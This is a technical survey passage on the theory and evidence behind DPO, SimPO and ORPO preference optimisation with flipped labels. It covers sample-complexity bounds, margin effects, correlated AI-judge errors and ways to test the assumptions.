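- model how annotators decide that a response is good, with separate error rates for good and bad ones;
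- replace the infinite ideal scores with a definite target, for example by capping the parameters or fixing a stopping time;
- show that updates with a fixed z₀ settle somewhere, even though they don't always lower the loss;
- bound the effect of the biased batch estimate;
- use a coverage condition to connect the loss on the dataset's responses to the true reward of the policy's own.

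## What is known about ORPO and SimPO, which use no reference policy?

DPO's guarantees about reward depend on its reference policy, π_ref. With π_ref in the loss, the policy that fits the preferences perfectly is also the one that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. SimPO and ORPO leave π_ref out of their losses, so their minimisers differ from DPO's, and a proof for either method must first establish what its minimiser is. Nobody appears to have published a bound on how many labels SimPO or ORPO needs, or a proof that training with either converges, even for clean labels.

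### Entropy in place of the KL penalty

For SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, work out part of the answer. They first leave out the length normalisation and the target margin m, so the predicted log-odds are β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x). If a reward r generates Bradley-Terry labels and the policy matches every preference, then

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

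This policy maximises the average reward plus β times the entropy, −Σ π log π, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Rewarding entropy is the same as penalising KL divergence from a policy that gives every response the same probability.

The starting model therefore has no influence on the target. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 to a clear answer (score 1), a vague one (0) and a fabricated one (−2). With β = 1 and perfectly learned scores, DPO gives the fabricated answer a probability of 0.07%, while the entropy-regularised policy gives it 3.5%, more than the starting model's 1%.

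Çağatan and Akgün also adapt DPO's lemmas to prove that every reward corresponds to exactly one policy, and that adding a function of the prompt to the reward doesn't change that policy. These results, which they call theoretical guarantees, describe what a policy can represent when the preferences are fully known. The results don't bound the error from a finite number of labels or from incomplete training.

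### How length enters SimPO's policy

With length normalisation but no margin, SimPO's score for a response is (β/|y|)·log π(y|x). To match the preferences, these scores must equal the true rewards up to a constant a that depends only on the prompt:

(β/|y|)·log π(y|x) = r(x,y) − a, so π(y|x) = exp(|y|·(r(x,y) − a)/β).

The value of a is set so that the probabilities add up to one. In DPO, the corresponding constant scales every response's probability by the same factor. Here the factor is applied once per token, so longer responses lose more probability.

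Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, one with 10 tokens and one with 20. With length normalisation, both must have the same average probability per token, P, so P¹⁰ + P²⁰ = 1. The short response then gets 62% of the probability and the long one 38%. If the long response is instead better by a score of 1, and β = 2, it gets 99.3%. Without length normalisation, it would get 62% with the same score advantage.

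Length normalisation makes the policy this decisive because it divides β by the length. If all responses have L tokens, SimPO's target is the entropy-regularised policy with β/L in place of β. For 200-token responses and β = 2, that is 0.01. When lengths differ, the policy maximises

(average of |y|·r(x,y) + β × entropy) / average length,

which is a reward per token, with long responses counting for more. This follows from the definition of a, which is the highest value that the ratio can reach.

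Such a small effective β makes the exact minimiser insensitive to some errors and very sensitive to others. If uniform label flips shrink every score gap by 40%, the best of several 200-token responses still gets nearly all the probability. But if two such responses are equally good and estimation error raises the score of one by 0.05 relative to the other, that response becomes about 150 times as likely.

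An exact minimiser over all possible text would also produce gibberish. If every coherent 100-token response outscored every gibberish one by 10, and β = 2, each coherent response would be about 10^217 times as likely as each gibberish one. But by the earlier count there are about 10^470 possible responses of this length, so the minimiser would still mostly produce gibberish unless more than 10^250 of them were coherent.

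Trained models don't behave like this, because the dataset contains no comparisons with gibberish and training leaves the probability of gibberish roughly where it was in the starting model. SimPO therefore relies on its starting model and on stopping early, which theorems about exact minimisers don't take into account.

### What the target margin does to the likelihood

When the margin m is positive, SimPO's loss is not the negative log-likelihood of any model in which exactly one of the two responses wins. Let u be SimPO's score for the labelled winner y_w minus its score for the loser y_l. If the loss −log σ(u − m) were a negative log-likelihood, y_w would beat y_l with probability σ(u − m) and, swapping the two responses, y_l would beat y_w with probability σ(−u − m). These probabilities add up to 1 when m = 0, but to less than 1 for any positive m. With m = 1, they add up to 0.54 at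 u = 0 and 0.90 at u = 3.

The missing probability could be the probability of a tie, which some extensions of Bradley-Terry allow. The dataset would then have to record ties, and the loss would need a term for them.

Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a margin a home advantage. In sport, the schedule decides which team plays at home, but SimPO always applies the handicap to the winning response, so the handicap depends on the outcome that the model is meant to predict. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) rewrites preference losses as estimates of a probability ratio and points out that this ratio equals 1 at the start of DPO training but is close to e^m for SimPO. With a margin of m = 1, SimPO starts by giving each recorded label a probability of about 27%.

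The margin also moves the target on clean data. If a share q of labels favours one response and labels are unlimited, the best u satisfies

q/(1−q) = σ(m + u)/σ(m − u).

In the toy example with scores 0, 1 and 2, the true log-odds are 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and 2 for C over A. With m = 1, SimPO's ideal values for the three pairs are 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88. No policy can have all three, because the value for C over A must equal the sum of the other two, which is 3.30. If all pairs are equally common, the best compromise puts neighbouring responses 1.54 apart. The policy then ranks the responses correctly but doesn't recover the reward, however many clean labels it gets.

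Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) suggest in *RainbowPO* that SimPO's margin, m, stands in for a reference policy. They imagine a policy that favours the winner of every pair by m/β in length-normalised log-probability. Using it as the reference turns length-normalised DPO into SimPO. Such a policy can't exist if the data contain the same pair labelled both ways. It also can't exist if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, because its preference for A over C would have to equal both m/β and 2m/β. With one pair per prompt it could exist, but it would favour the recorded winner even where the label is wrong.

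Their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct give the idea some support. Adding a margin to DPO, which already has a reference policy, lowered its raw win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 42.3% to 39.9%. Mixing the imagined reference with the real one in length-normalised DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.3% to 47.5%. They used preference pairs labelled by a reward model and added no label flips.

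### How flips change SimPO's ideal margin

Uniform flips make q, in the formula for the best u, differ from the true preference p. The table gives the results for ε = 0.2.

| True probability p | m = 0, clean | m = 0, flips | m = 1, clean | m = 1, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 1.29 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 3.90 | 1.93 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 5.59 | 2.11 |

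The columns for m = 0 match DPO's log-odds. A margin enlarges every target, so it partly offsets the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. But no single m restores the correct log-odds on every pair. The required m is 0.85 for a pair with p = 0.55, 1.13 for p = 0.8, and 2.08 for p = 0.95. If ε is below 0.5, u keeps the correct sign on each pair whatever the margin.

Correcting the loss for a known flip rate is harder with a margin. The rDPO correction still removes the bias, but the corrected loss stays convex in u only if

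m ≤ ½·log((1−ε)/ε),

which is 0.69 at ε = 0.2. Most of the margins that Meng and colleagues recommend are higher than that.

Flipped labels can also make SimPO's loss non-convex, even without any correction. SimPO divides by length, so for log-linear policies the normalising constant cancels only when both responses are equally long. The leftover term keeps the loss convex if the winner is shorter, but the loss need not be convex if the winner is longer. A flip swaps the winner and loser, so it can turn a convex term into a non-convex one.

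### ORPO's two terms on noisy labels

ORPO's supervised term, −log P_w, trains the policy to imitate whichever response the label favours. If every careful annotator would prefer y to y′ but labels flip with probability ε, its average is

−(1−ε)·log P(y) − ε·log P(y′),

so the policy imitates the worse response a fraction ε of the time. When preferences are not unanimous, it also imitates the less popular response on clean labels, a fraction 1−p of the time.

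If responses have equal lengths and the policy can represent any distribution, minimizing the supervised term alone makes the policy reproduce the distribution of recorded winners. When labels are flipped at rate ε, that distribution is a mixture of the clean winners, with weight 1−2ε, and the unfiltered responses in the dataset, with weight 2ε. In the toy example with pairs from the reference policy, imitating clean winners raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.95. With 20% flips it reaches only 0.85, so 60% of the gain remains. If lengths differ, the per-token average gives long winners less weight.

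ORPO's odds-ratio term is a logistic loss in z, with no reference policy. Here z is the log of the ratio between the winner's odds of generation, P_w/(1−P_w), and the loser's, P_l/(1−P_l). If a pair had unlimited labels and a fraction q of them favored the winner, the term by itself would be lowest at z = log(q/(1−q)), so flipped labels shrink z just as they shrink DPO's log-odds. Hong and colleagues show that the term's gradient raises log P_w with weight σ(−z)/(1−P_w) and lowers log P_l with weight σ(−z)/(1−P_l). The factor 1/(1−P) grows with P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9, although they write that the denominators amplify the gradient when the likelihood is low.

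Adding the two gradients shows that a small share of flipped labels can cancel the penalty's downward push on the worse response. When both responses have P = 0.5 and the penalty's weight λ is 0.1, each label pushes the winner's log-probability up with a weight of 1.1 and the loser's down with a weight of 0.1. If more than 1 in 12 labels favour the worse response, the average push on it is upward. At λ = 0.25, the top of the range that Hong and colleagues used for their larger models, the threshold is 1 in 6. The better response still gets the larger upward push, so the policy learns the right ranking while making both responses more likely.

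Training a model to imitate preferred responses also raises the probability of rejected ones, even when no labels are flipped. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too. This suggests that imitating a wrongly labelled response may do little harm if the two responses are similar in style and content, since the model learns how to hold a dialogue from either one.

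The benefit of ORPO's supervised term depends on where the responses come from. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass on its own responses, ORPO left the length-controlled win rate at its starting value of 22.9%, while DPO raised it to 38.0% and SimPO to 48.0%. The model probably learned little from imitating its own better responses, and ORPO's penalty was too weak to add much.

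### RainbowPO's inequality

The two methods look related because both use length-normalised probabilities. Zhao and colleagues make the relation precise by proving that

log[P_w/(1−P_w)] − log[P_l/(1−P_l)] ≥ (log P_w − log P_l)/(1−P_l).

A larger value inside the logistic function means a lower loss, so ORPO's odds-ratio term is at most

−log σ( (log P_w − log P_l)/(1−P_l) ).

This is SimPO's loss with m = 0 and 1/(1−P_l) in place of β. When P_l is between 0.5 and 0.6, that factor is between 2 and 2.5, the range Meng and colleagues recommend for β.

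Zhao and colleagues assume that the policy already ranks the pair correctly, but the inequality holds without this assumption. The log-odds of generation are a convex function of log P, with slope 1/(1−P). The right-hand side is the change along the tangent at P_l, and a convex function never falls below its tangent. For a wrongly ranked pair with P_w = 0.4 and P_l = 0.5, the left-hand side is −0.41 and the right-hand side is −0.45. The bound therefore also covers pairs with flipped labels where the policy's ranking disagrees with the label.

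The inequality doesn't give ORPO a guarantee, and wouldn't even if SimPO had a sample-complexity theorem. Lowering an upper bound on a loss doesn't necessarily minimise the loss, and here the quantity that replaces β changes whenever P_l does. The inequality also leaves out the supervised term, which supplies most of the gradient.

### Does entropy regularisation keep training stable?

Since SimPO corresponds to an entropy bonus, Çağatan and Akgün tested whether such a bonus could replace the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model and a length-normalised entropy bonus. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

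At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable with a KL penalty, but with the entropy bonus, models of all three sizes soon over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point with the bonus, but did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point with the bonus, even at half that learning rate.

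Their explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, which limits the drift, while an entropy bonus grows as the policy makes its own responses less likely, so nothing limits the drift. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶, which suggests that the bonus contributed to the instability. The reversal did not prevent it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each setting was run only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

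They also ran ordinary offline SimPO on the smallest model with the same kind of data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it trained well. This fits the idea that SimPO needs small steps to stay near its starting point. None of these experiments varied the amount of label noise.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training a reference policy mainly supplies a bounded margin, which SimPO's fixed m can replace. Their evidence is that the reference policy's log-probability gap between winners and losers stayed within a narrow range during DPO training. But they plotted batch averages, so the margins the reference policy supplies may still differ widely between individual pairs.

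### Tests with flipped labels

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* tested SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with deliberately flipped labels. The average benchmark score was 24.9 with 10% of labels flipped and 23.1 with 20%. In the paper's main comparison, without added flips, DPO averaged 19.9 and ORPO 22.1 on the same model. SimPO therefore seems to tolerate this much noise fairly well. However, each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses according to a reward model, so most of the original labels were probably clear-cut.

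The paper's own method gives each pair a separate margin, which is larger where the policy already scores the preferred response much higher and smaller where the two scores are close. A theorem relates this method to label smoothing when the changes in margin are small. The paper presents the result as a link to rDPO, but the formula it gives for rDPO is the one for cDPO. The theorem doesn't cover how many labels are needed or whether training converges.

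SimPO may be especially sensitive to label flips that depend on the content of the responses. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) model each pair's flip rate with features such as the responses' length and predictability. In their tests with content-dependent flips, DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive of the existing methods. Their fix for DPO estimates each flip rate ε during training and fits the exact probability of the noisy label. SimPO can't use this approach directly unless its margin m is 0, because with a positive margin the probabilities of the two possible labels don't add up to one.

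No published test of ORPO with deliberately flipped labels seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who used ORPO to train Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on a cleaned version of similar size. Cleaning raised the win rate from 87.9% to 91.4% on AlpacaEval 1 and from 11.3% to 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2. The second difference is smaller than its margin of error, and nobody knows how many labels the cleaning corrected.

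### Which assumptions would give a guarantee?

The simplest way to get a guarantee for SimPO is to remove the features that separate it from DPO. If m = 0, all responses have L tokens and the policy is log-linear, SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference policy and β/L in place of β. The loss is then convex, and the rDPO bound on parameter error applies if the flip rate is known and the rDPO correction is used. But the number of labels in that bound grows as 1/β² for DPO, which becomes L²/β² for SimPO. With β = 2 and L = 200, the bound therefore requires 100 times as many labels as it does for DPO at β = 0.1, if the other constants are equal. Another limitation is that the guarantee would be for the entropy-regularised policy, which over all possible text would mostly produce gibberish.

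Putting the reference policy back would give a more useful target. The mixing method of Zhao and colleagues does this with a weight α between 0 and 1. Without a margin, its ideal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^α · exp(|y|·(r(x,y) − a)/β),

so text that the starting model would almost never write stays unlikely if α is large enough. For equal lengths this is DPO with a modified reference policy, and DPO's theorems apply under their usual conditions, including coverage. Unequal lengths would need a new optimisation proof because the loss may not be convex.

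A weaker result holds for SimPO as people use it, with a margin and unequal lengths. Suppose the policy class is finite, the logarithm of its size is again about 13, and u always lies between −5 and 5. With m = 1, the loss on any label then varies by at most 6. The textbook argument used for KTO shows that about 93,000 labels bring the expected loss of the best-fitting policy within 0.1 of the lowest in the class. The expected loss here is measured on noisy labels, and the result covers only estimation error.

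A sample-size guarantee for ORPO first needs a definition of success, because the two terms of its loss have different targets. One option is to treat ORPO as imitation with a small correction. If the average token probabilities stay well below 1, the odds-ratio term has a bounded gradient, and for small λ the minimiser should stay close to the distribution of recorded winners. Standard results for maximum likelihood could then give a sample size. Under uniform label flips, the target would be a mixture of true winners and unfiltered responses. Such a theorem would guarantee little more than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses already achieves. A proof that the odds-ratio term improves the policy would have to relate the odds of generating a response to annotators' preferences.

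## Which assumptions hold in real language-model training?

The rDPO theorem comes with an explicit sample size, so anyone can put a real model's numbers into it. Leaving out constants, Chowdhury and colleagues guarantee a suboptimality gap of at most Δ from κd/(Δ²c²β²(1−2ε)²) comparisons. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, plausible values are:

| Quantity | Value | Factor in the sample size |
|---|---|---|
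| Parameters, d | 4,096, the width of the last hidden state | 4,096 |
| Coverage constant, κ | equal to d | 4,096 |
| Curvature constant, c | 0.0177, for log-odds up to 4 | 3,200 |
| β | 0.1 | 100 |
| Gap, Δ | 0.1, with rewards scaled to at most 1 | 100 |
| Flip rate, ε | 25% | 4 |

The product is about 2 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. Anthropic's dialogue dataset has 170,000, and a typical DPO run in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used at most 128,000 (1,000 steps of 128 pairs). With 170,000 comparisons, the formula bounds the gap only at about 11,000, although no reward exceeds 1.

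Noise is the smallest factor. With perfectly clean labels, the requirement would still be 5 × 10¹⁴ comparisons, because d and κ together contribute a factor of 17 million, and c and β another factor of 320,000. The value used for d is also low, since a language model's output layer has 4,096 weights for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, d and κ would each be 50,000 times larger, and the total would be 5 × 10²⁴.

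The formula is only an upper bound on the labels needed, so none of this means that DPO training fails. GPT-2-large, the model in the IMDb experiment, has 1,280-dimensional hidden states. With that dimension, 40% of labels flipped and the other values unchanged, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ comparisons, yet rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99 with 10,000.

The lower bound for randomised labels is far smaller. Again ignoring constants, estimating the log-odds on the training pairs to within 0.1 takes at least about 500,000 labels when d is 4,096 and 25% of labels are flipped. The two bounds limit different errors, so they aren't the ends of one range, but nearly all the difference between them comes from κ, c and β, which aren't in the lower bound.

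### Independent labels

The proofs treat each label's random error as unrelated to the others, so that the errors cancel as n grows. AI judges break this assumption when several of them vote on the same pair. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on pairs with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

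k / (1 + (k−1)ρ),

which is 3.5 here. On UltraFeedback it was 3.4.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators per item. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges.

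Both papers measure errors on the same pair, but the rDPO theorem uses one label per pair and needs errors to be independent between pairs. Neither paper measures this, and it's probably false, since a judge that favours long answers makes the same mistake on many pairs. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs and any two of that annotator's errors have a correlation of 0.01, the formula for judges implies that 170,000 labels estimate an average about as precisely as 15,500 independent ones. If a single AI judge labels everything with the same correlation, the 170,000 labels are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and adding more labels hardly changes that.

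Pairs can also share prompts. In the IMDb experiment, each opening supplied up to six pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a tiny test on sonnets. In that test, 65 pairs from 65 prompts improved a text-overlap score by 0.28 points, while 325 pairs from 65 prompts gave no improvement. The difference is too small to prove much, but it is consistent with repeated prompts adding little information.

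A proof could instead assume independence between annotators or between prompts, and the relevant sample size would then be closer to the number of annotators or prompts than to the number of labels. With a single AI judge, there are no other annotators to average over, so the theorem would have to treat the judge's habits as a bias.

### A known and uniform flip rate

rDPO can cancel the bias from flipped labels if the flip rate is known. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning the rate by cross-validation, but ordinary held-out labels are poorly suited to this because they are flipped in the same way. With plenty of data, the DPO loss on noisy held-out labels is lowest for a policy trained without any correction. Held-out accuracy depends only on which response the policy ranks higher, so it barely changes with the assumed rate.

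Overestimating the flip rate is worse than underestimating it. For a pair with p = 0.8 and a true flip rate of 20%, the correct target log-odds are 1.39. Assuming a rate of 10% gives 0.97, and assuming 30% gives 2.94. At an assumed rate of 32%, the target becomes infinite.

Annotators also find some pairs harder than others, so the rate of flipped labels is unlikely to be uniform. Luo and colleagues simulated annotator bias by concentrating flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. RW-DPO had the lowest error on every measure when the features were skewed. They report that no method can correct flips on pairs where the two responses are nearly equal in quality.

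A flip rate below 50% on every pair is enough to preserve the majority preference, and Trim-K requires only an upper limit on the number of flips. Neither of these weaker conditions is enough to recover the correct log-odds.

### Bounded margins

The theorem needs a cap on log-odds because the curvature constant c would otherwise be zero. The cap of 4 in the calculation is realistic for some runs. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the HelpSteer3 dataset and found an average margin of 14.9 on validation pairs at β = 0.2, which corresponds to log-odds of 3.0. But c depends on the largest log-odds the policy class permits, which must be higher than the average.

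Even the average is hard to measure. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports log-odds of about 7 for length-normalised DPO when computed with 4-bit weights, and about 3 when computed with 16-bit weights on the unquantised base model. Using one number rather than the other as the cap would change the sample size by a factor of 2,500.

Margins grow much larger in other runs. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026), DPO's margin reached 1,041 on clean labels, but only 114 with 5% of labels flipped, 97 with 10% and 64 with 20%. Their theory predicts this sharp drop, because flips cap the ideal margin at log((1−ε)/ε)/β, where ε is the flip rate. At β = 0.1 this formula gives 29, 22 and 14, about a quarter of the measured values. Xu et al. account for the difference with a smaller effective β, which they fit to the clean-label run and then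 keep fixed.

The agreement doesn't confirm that training had reached a finite minimiser. Their theorem averages over the flips on a pair, as if every pair had many labels, but when each pair has only one label, a flexible model can also fit the flipped labels. The measured margins could also have stayed finite because pairs interfered with each other or because training ended.

The same paper proves that adding any label smoothing to SimPO gives a single pair a finite, stable margin. Without smoothing, the margin grows forever. With the recommended 5% smoothing and β = 0.1, the stable point is a difference of about 29 in average log-probability per token. Real training is unlikely to reach it, because tokens in the preferred response would have to be, on a geometric average, trillions of times as likely as tokens in the rejected one. The smoothed loss had the highest average score on IFEval,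 a test of instruction following, for three models, but this is little evidence of whether training reached the stable point.

Yang and colleagues replace the cap on the whole policy class with the assumption that training stays within some distance of the reference parameters. This assumption is more plausible for short runs, but they warn that the curvature in that region can still be very small. A finer proof could use the average slope over the preference pairs instead of the smallest.

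### Fixed features

With fixed features, the margin is linear in the parameters and the loss is convex. Real training changes the whole network, including the hidden states that the theory treats as fixed features. Direct measurements of how these hidden states change during DPO are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared models before and after training and found that features moved little under reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and more under supervised fine-tuning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed individual features through 13 checkpoints of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. About ten features accounted for most of the change, and the largest shift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27.

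These results only partly support the assumption. The features in the log-linear theory come from the last hidden state, close to where the second study found the most change. DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, as supervised fine-tuning does, so its features may change more than they do under reinforcement learning.

Linearisation requires a weaker condition, that the parameters stay close to their starting values. The margin is then approximately linear in the change in parameters, and its features are the gradients of the log-probabilities at the start. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this approximation to turn DPO into logistic regression. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the approximation holds when fine-tuning includes a penalty on moving the parameters away from their starting values.

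The linearised model has as many features as the network has parameters, so it can usually fit every label, as the sparsity paper assumes. Without a penalty or early stopping, its parameters then grow until the linear approximation fails. A useful sample-size formula would also need to replace d with an effective dimension that counts only the directions in which training can move the parameters far.

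### Coverage

Under the coverage assumption, accuracy on the dataset's responses carries over to the trained policy's responses. Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate of κ ≈ d assumes that features vary by similar amounts in every direction. There seems to be no published measurement of κ for a language model, so the 4,096 in the calculation is a guess.

Kruzhilov's experiments allow a rough check of the other measure of coverage, the average ratio C(π). An average ratio is always at least as large as the exponential of the average log-ratio, so

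C(π) ≥ exp(KL divergence from the reference policy).

With Kruzhilov's β of 0.01, the KL divergence after training was 0.54 per token. If that rate holds for a 100-token response, the total is 54 and C(π) is at least 3 × 10²³. For C(π) to be 100 or less, the KL divergence of the whole response must be at most 4.6. This β is well below the usual 0.1, so other policies may stay closer to the reference.

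Feature coverage can be far better than this ratio suggests, because labels on one response also provide information about others with similar features. The theorems for χPO and PEPO require only a weaker condition, coverage of the best policy.

### An exact minimiser

The rDPO theorem has no term for unfinished training, and this omission can be misleading. For a finite preference, the ideal DPO margin is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β should always move the policy further. In Kruzhilov's results for stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, but at β = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved.

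The reason is that β also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov models training on a pair as stopping when its gradient falls below a tolerance t, which gives a margin of

h = log(β/t − 1)/β, if β is above 2t.

Below that threshold, training makes no progress. In these runs t was about 0.0006, so the model predicts no movement for β below 0.0012 and the most movement near β = 0.0028. Optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect by rescaling the gradients, but it still appeared in tests with AdamW when β was very small.

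Im and Li avoid the assumption by analysing a policy after a limited number of steps, but their guarantee covers only ranking and a very short period of training. A bound can also include the optimisation error. For a log-linear policy, a developer could measure the slope of the loss when training stops and divide it by the curvature, as in the rDPO proof, but a tiny curvature would again make the bound loose.

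| Assumption | Role in the proofs | Does it hold in practice? | Weaker condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | random errors cancel as n grows | no for AI judges on the same pair; unknown across pairs | independence between annotators or prompts |
| Known, uniform flip rate | the loss can cancel the bias | rarely, unless someone randomises the labels | a limit on the number of flips, or a rate below 50% on every pair |
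| Bounded margins | keeps curvature above zero | average log-odds are near 3 in some runs and far higher in others | training stays near the reference policy |
| Fixed features | makes the loss convex | unknown for DPO; small movement under reinforcement learning | a linear approximation around the starting model |
| Coverage | carries accuracy over to new responses | no measurement of κ; poor density coverage in some runs | coverage of the best policy only |
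| Exact minimiser | removes optimisation error | no | a limited number of steps, or a bound on the remaining slope |

### Is the theory still useful?

A bound with a useless absolute value could still rank design choices and predict trends. Some predictions about noise hold up, including Im and Li's prediction that well-separated data tolerate more flipped labels. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane fitted one constant to clean data and report an 8% error in their prediction for noisy labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), reversing the labels that a reward model disagreed with (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a set of Reddit summaries) helped DPO overall. That fits the claim that wrong labels limit a policy's performance, although Yeh and Li found that a similar reversal did harm on other datasets.

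The sample-size formula is less reliable as a guide to design. In the formula, lowering the cap on log-odds from 4 to 2 divides the number of comparisons needed by 35, while cutting the flip rate from 25% to 10% divides it by only 2.6. Most of the factor of 35 comes from a proof that gives every pair the smallest possible slope, so these figures don't show that capping the policy matters far more than cleaning the labels. A cap of 2 would also stop the policy from expressing any preference above 88%.

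Evidence on dataset size is also weak. The bound predicts that quadrupling the labels will halve the gap. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trained reward models on subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 62.8% with 5% of the data to 70.6% with 10%, then peaked at 71.1% with 15% and fell to 69.8% with 30%. A square-root law with independent labels would not produce that fall, but the method chose the most useful pairs first, so the larger sets also had lower average quality. Testing the law properly requires random subsets of the same data.

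Moving features and shared judges undermine some predictions more than others. The calculation of how flips shift the ideal margin on a single pair doesn't assume fixed features or independence between pairs. The 1/√n rate does assume independence, and its constants depend on the features. A developer therefore has more reason to trust the theory about the direction of the bias from flips than about how many extra labels would compensate for it.

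### How to check the assumptions

Items with known answers can show whether the flip rate is uniform. With 100 items in each of two groups, such as pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, a difference between 10% and 30% errors would be more than three standard errors. The known answers don't have to be perfect if the aim is to measure mistakes that judges share. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their trusted labels, the average correlation between judges changed only from 0.208 to 0.226.

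The same items can test whether errors are independent across pairs. Suppose many annotators each answer 40 of them, and the overall error rate is 20%. If errors are independent, the annotators' individual error rates should have a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. A standard deviation of 10 points would imply a correlation of 0.04 between two errors by the same annotator. With that correlation and 1,000 pairs per annotator, 170,000 labels carry about as much information as 4,300 independent ones. Repeated labels on ordinary pairs help separate this effect from honest disagreement, especially if some repeats go to the same person.

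Estimating the triangle-curl requires three responses to the same prompt and many separate labels on each of the three pairs. Labels derived from a score for each response can't be used, because scores can never form a cycle. Wills and colleagues also require finite log-odds, so unanimous pairs need special treatment. Squaring the estimated sum of log-odds around a triangle would exaggerate the violation, because with m labels on each evenly split pair, random error adds about 12/m, or 1.2 for 10 labels. A developer can largely remove this bias by splitting each pair's labels into two halves, estimating the sum from each half and multiplying the two results. Averaging over many prompts then reduces the remaining error. A positive result wouldn't prove that people's preferences are inconsistent, since uniform flips can also produce one.

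A large KL divergence is a quick sign of poor coverage, by the inequality above, but a small one doesn't prove that coverage is good. Measuring feature coverage takes more work. A developer can sample responses from the reference and trained policies, compute how much their hidden states vary in each direction, and find the largest ratio between the two policies' variances. If the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, this needs well over 4,096 responses from each policy, because small samples underestimate the smallest variances and inflate the ratio.

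A more direct test is to label pairs of responses that the trained policy generates, then compare the policy's accuracy on those pairs with its accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset. With about 400 new labels, the standard error of the accuracy on generated pairs is at most 2.5 percentage points. A large drop would show that the policy's scores are unreliable on its own responses. People should supply at least some of the labels, because an AI judge that also labelled the training data may repeat the errors the policy learned.
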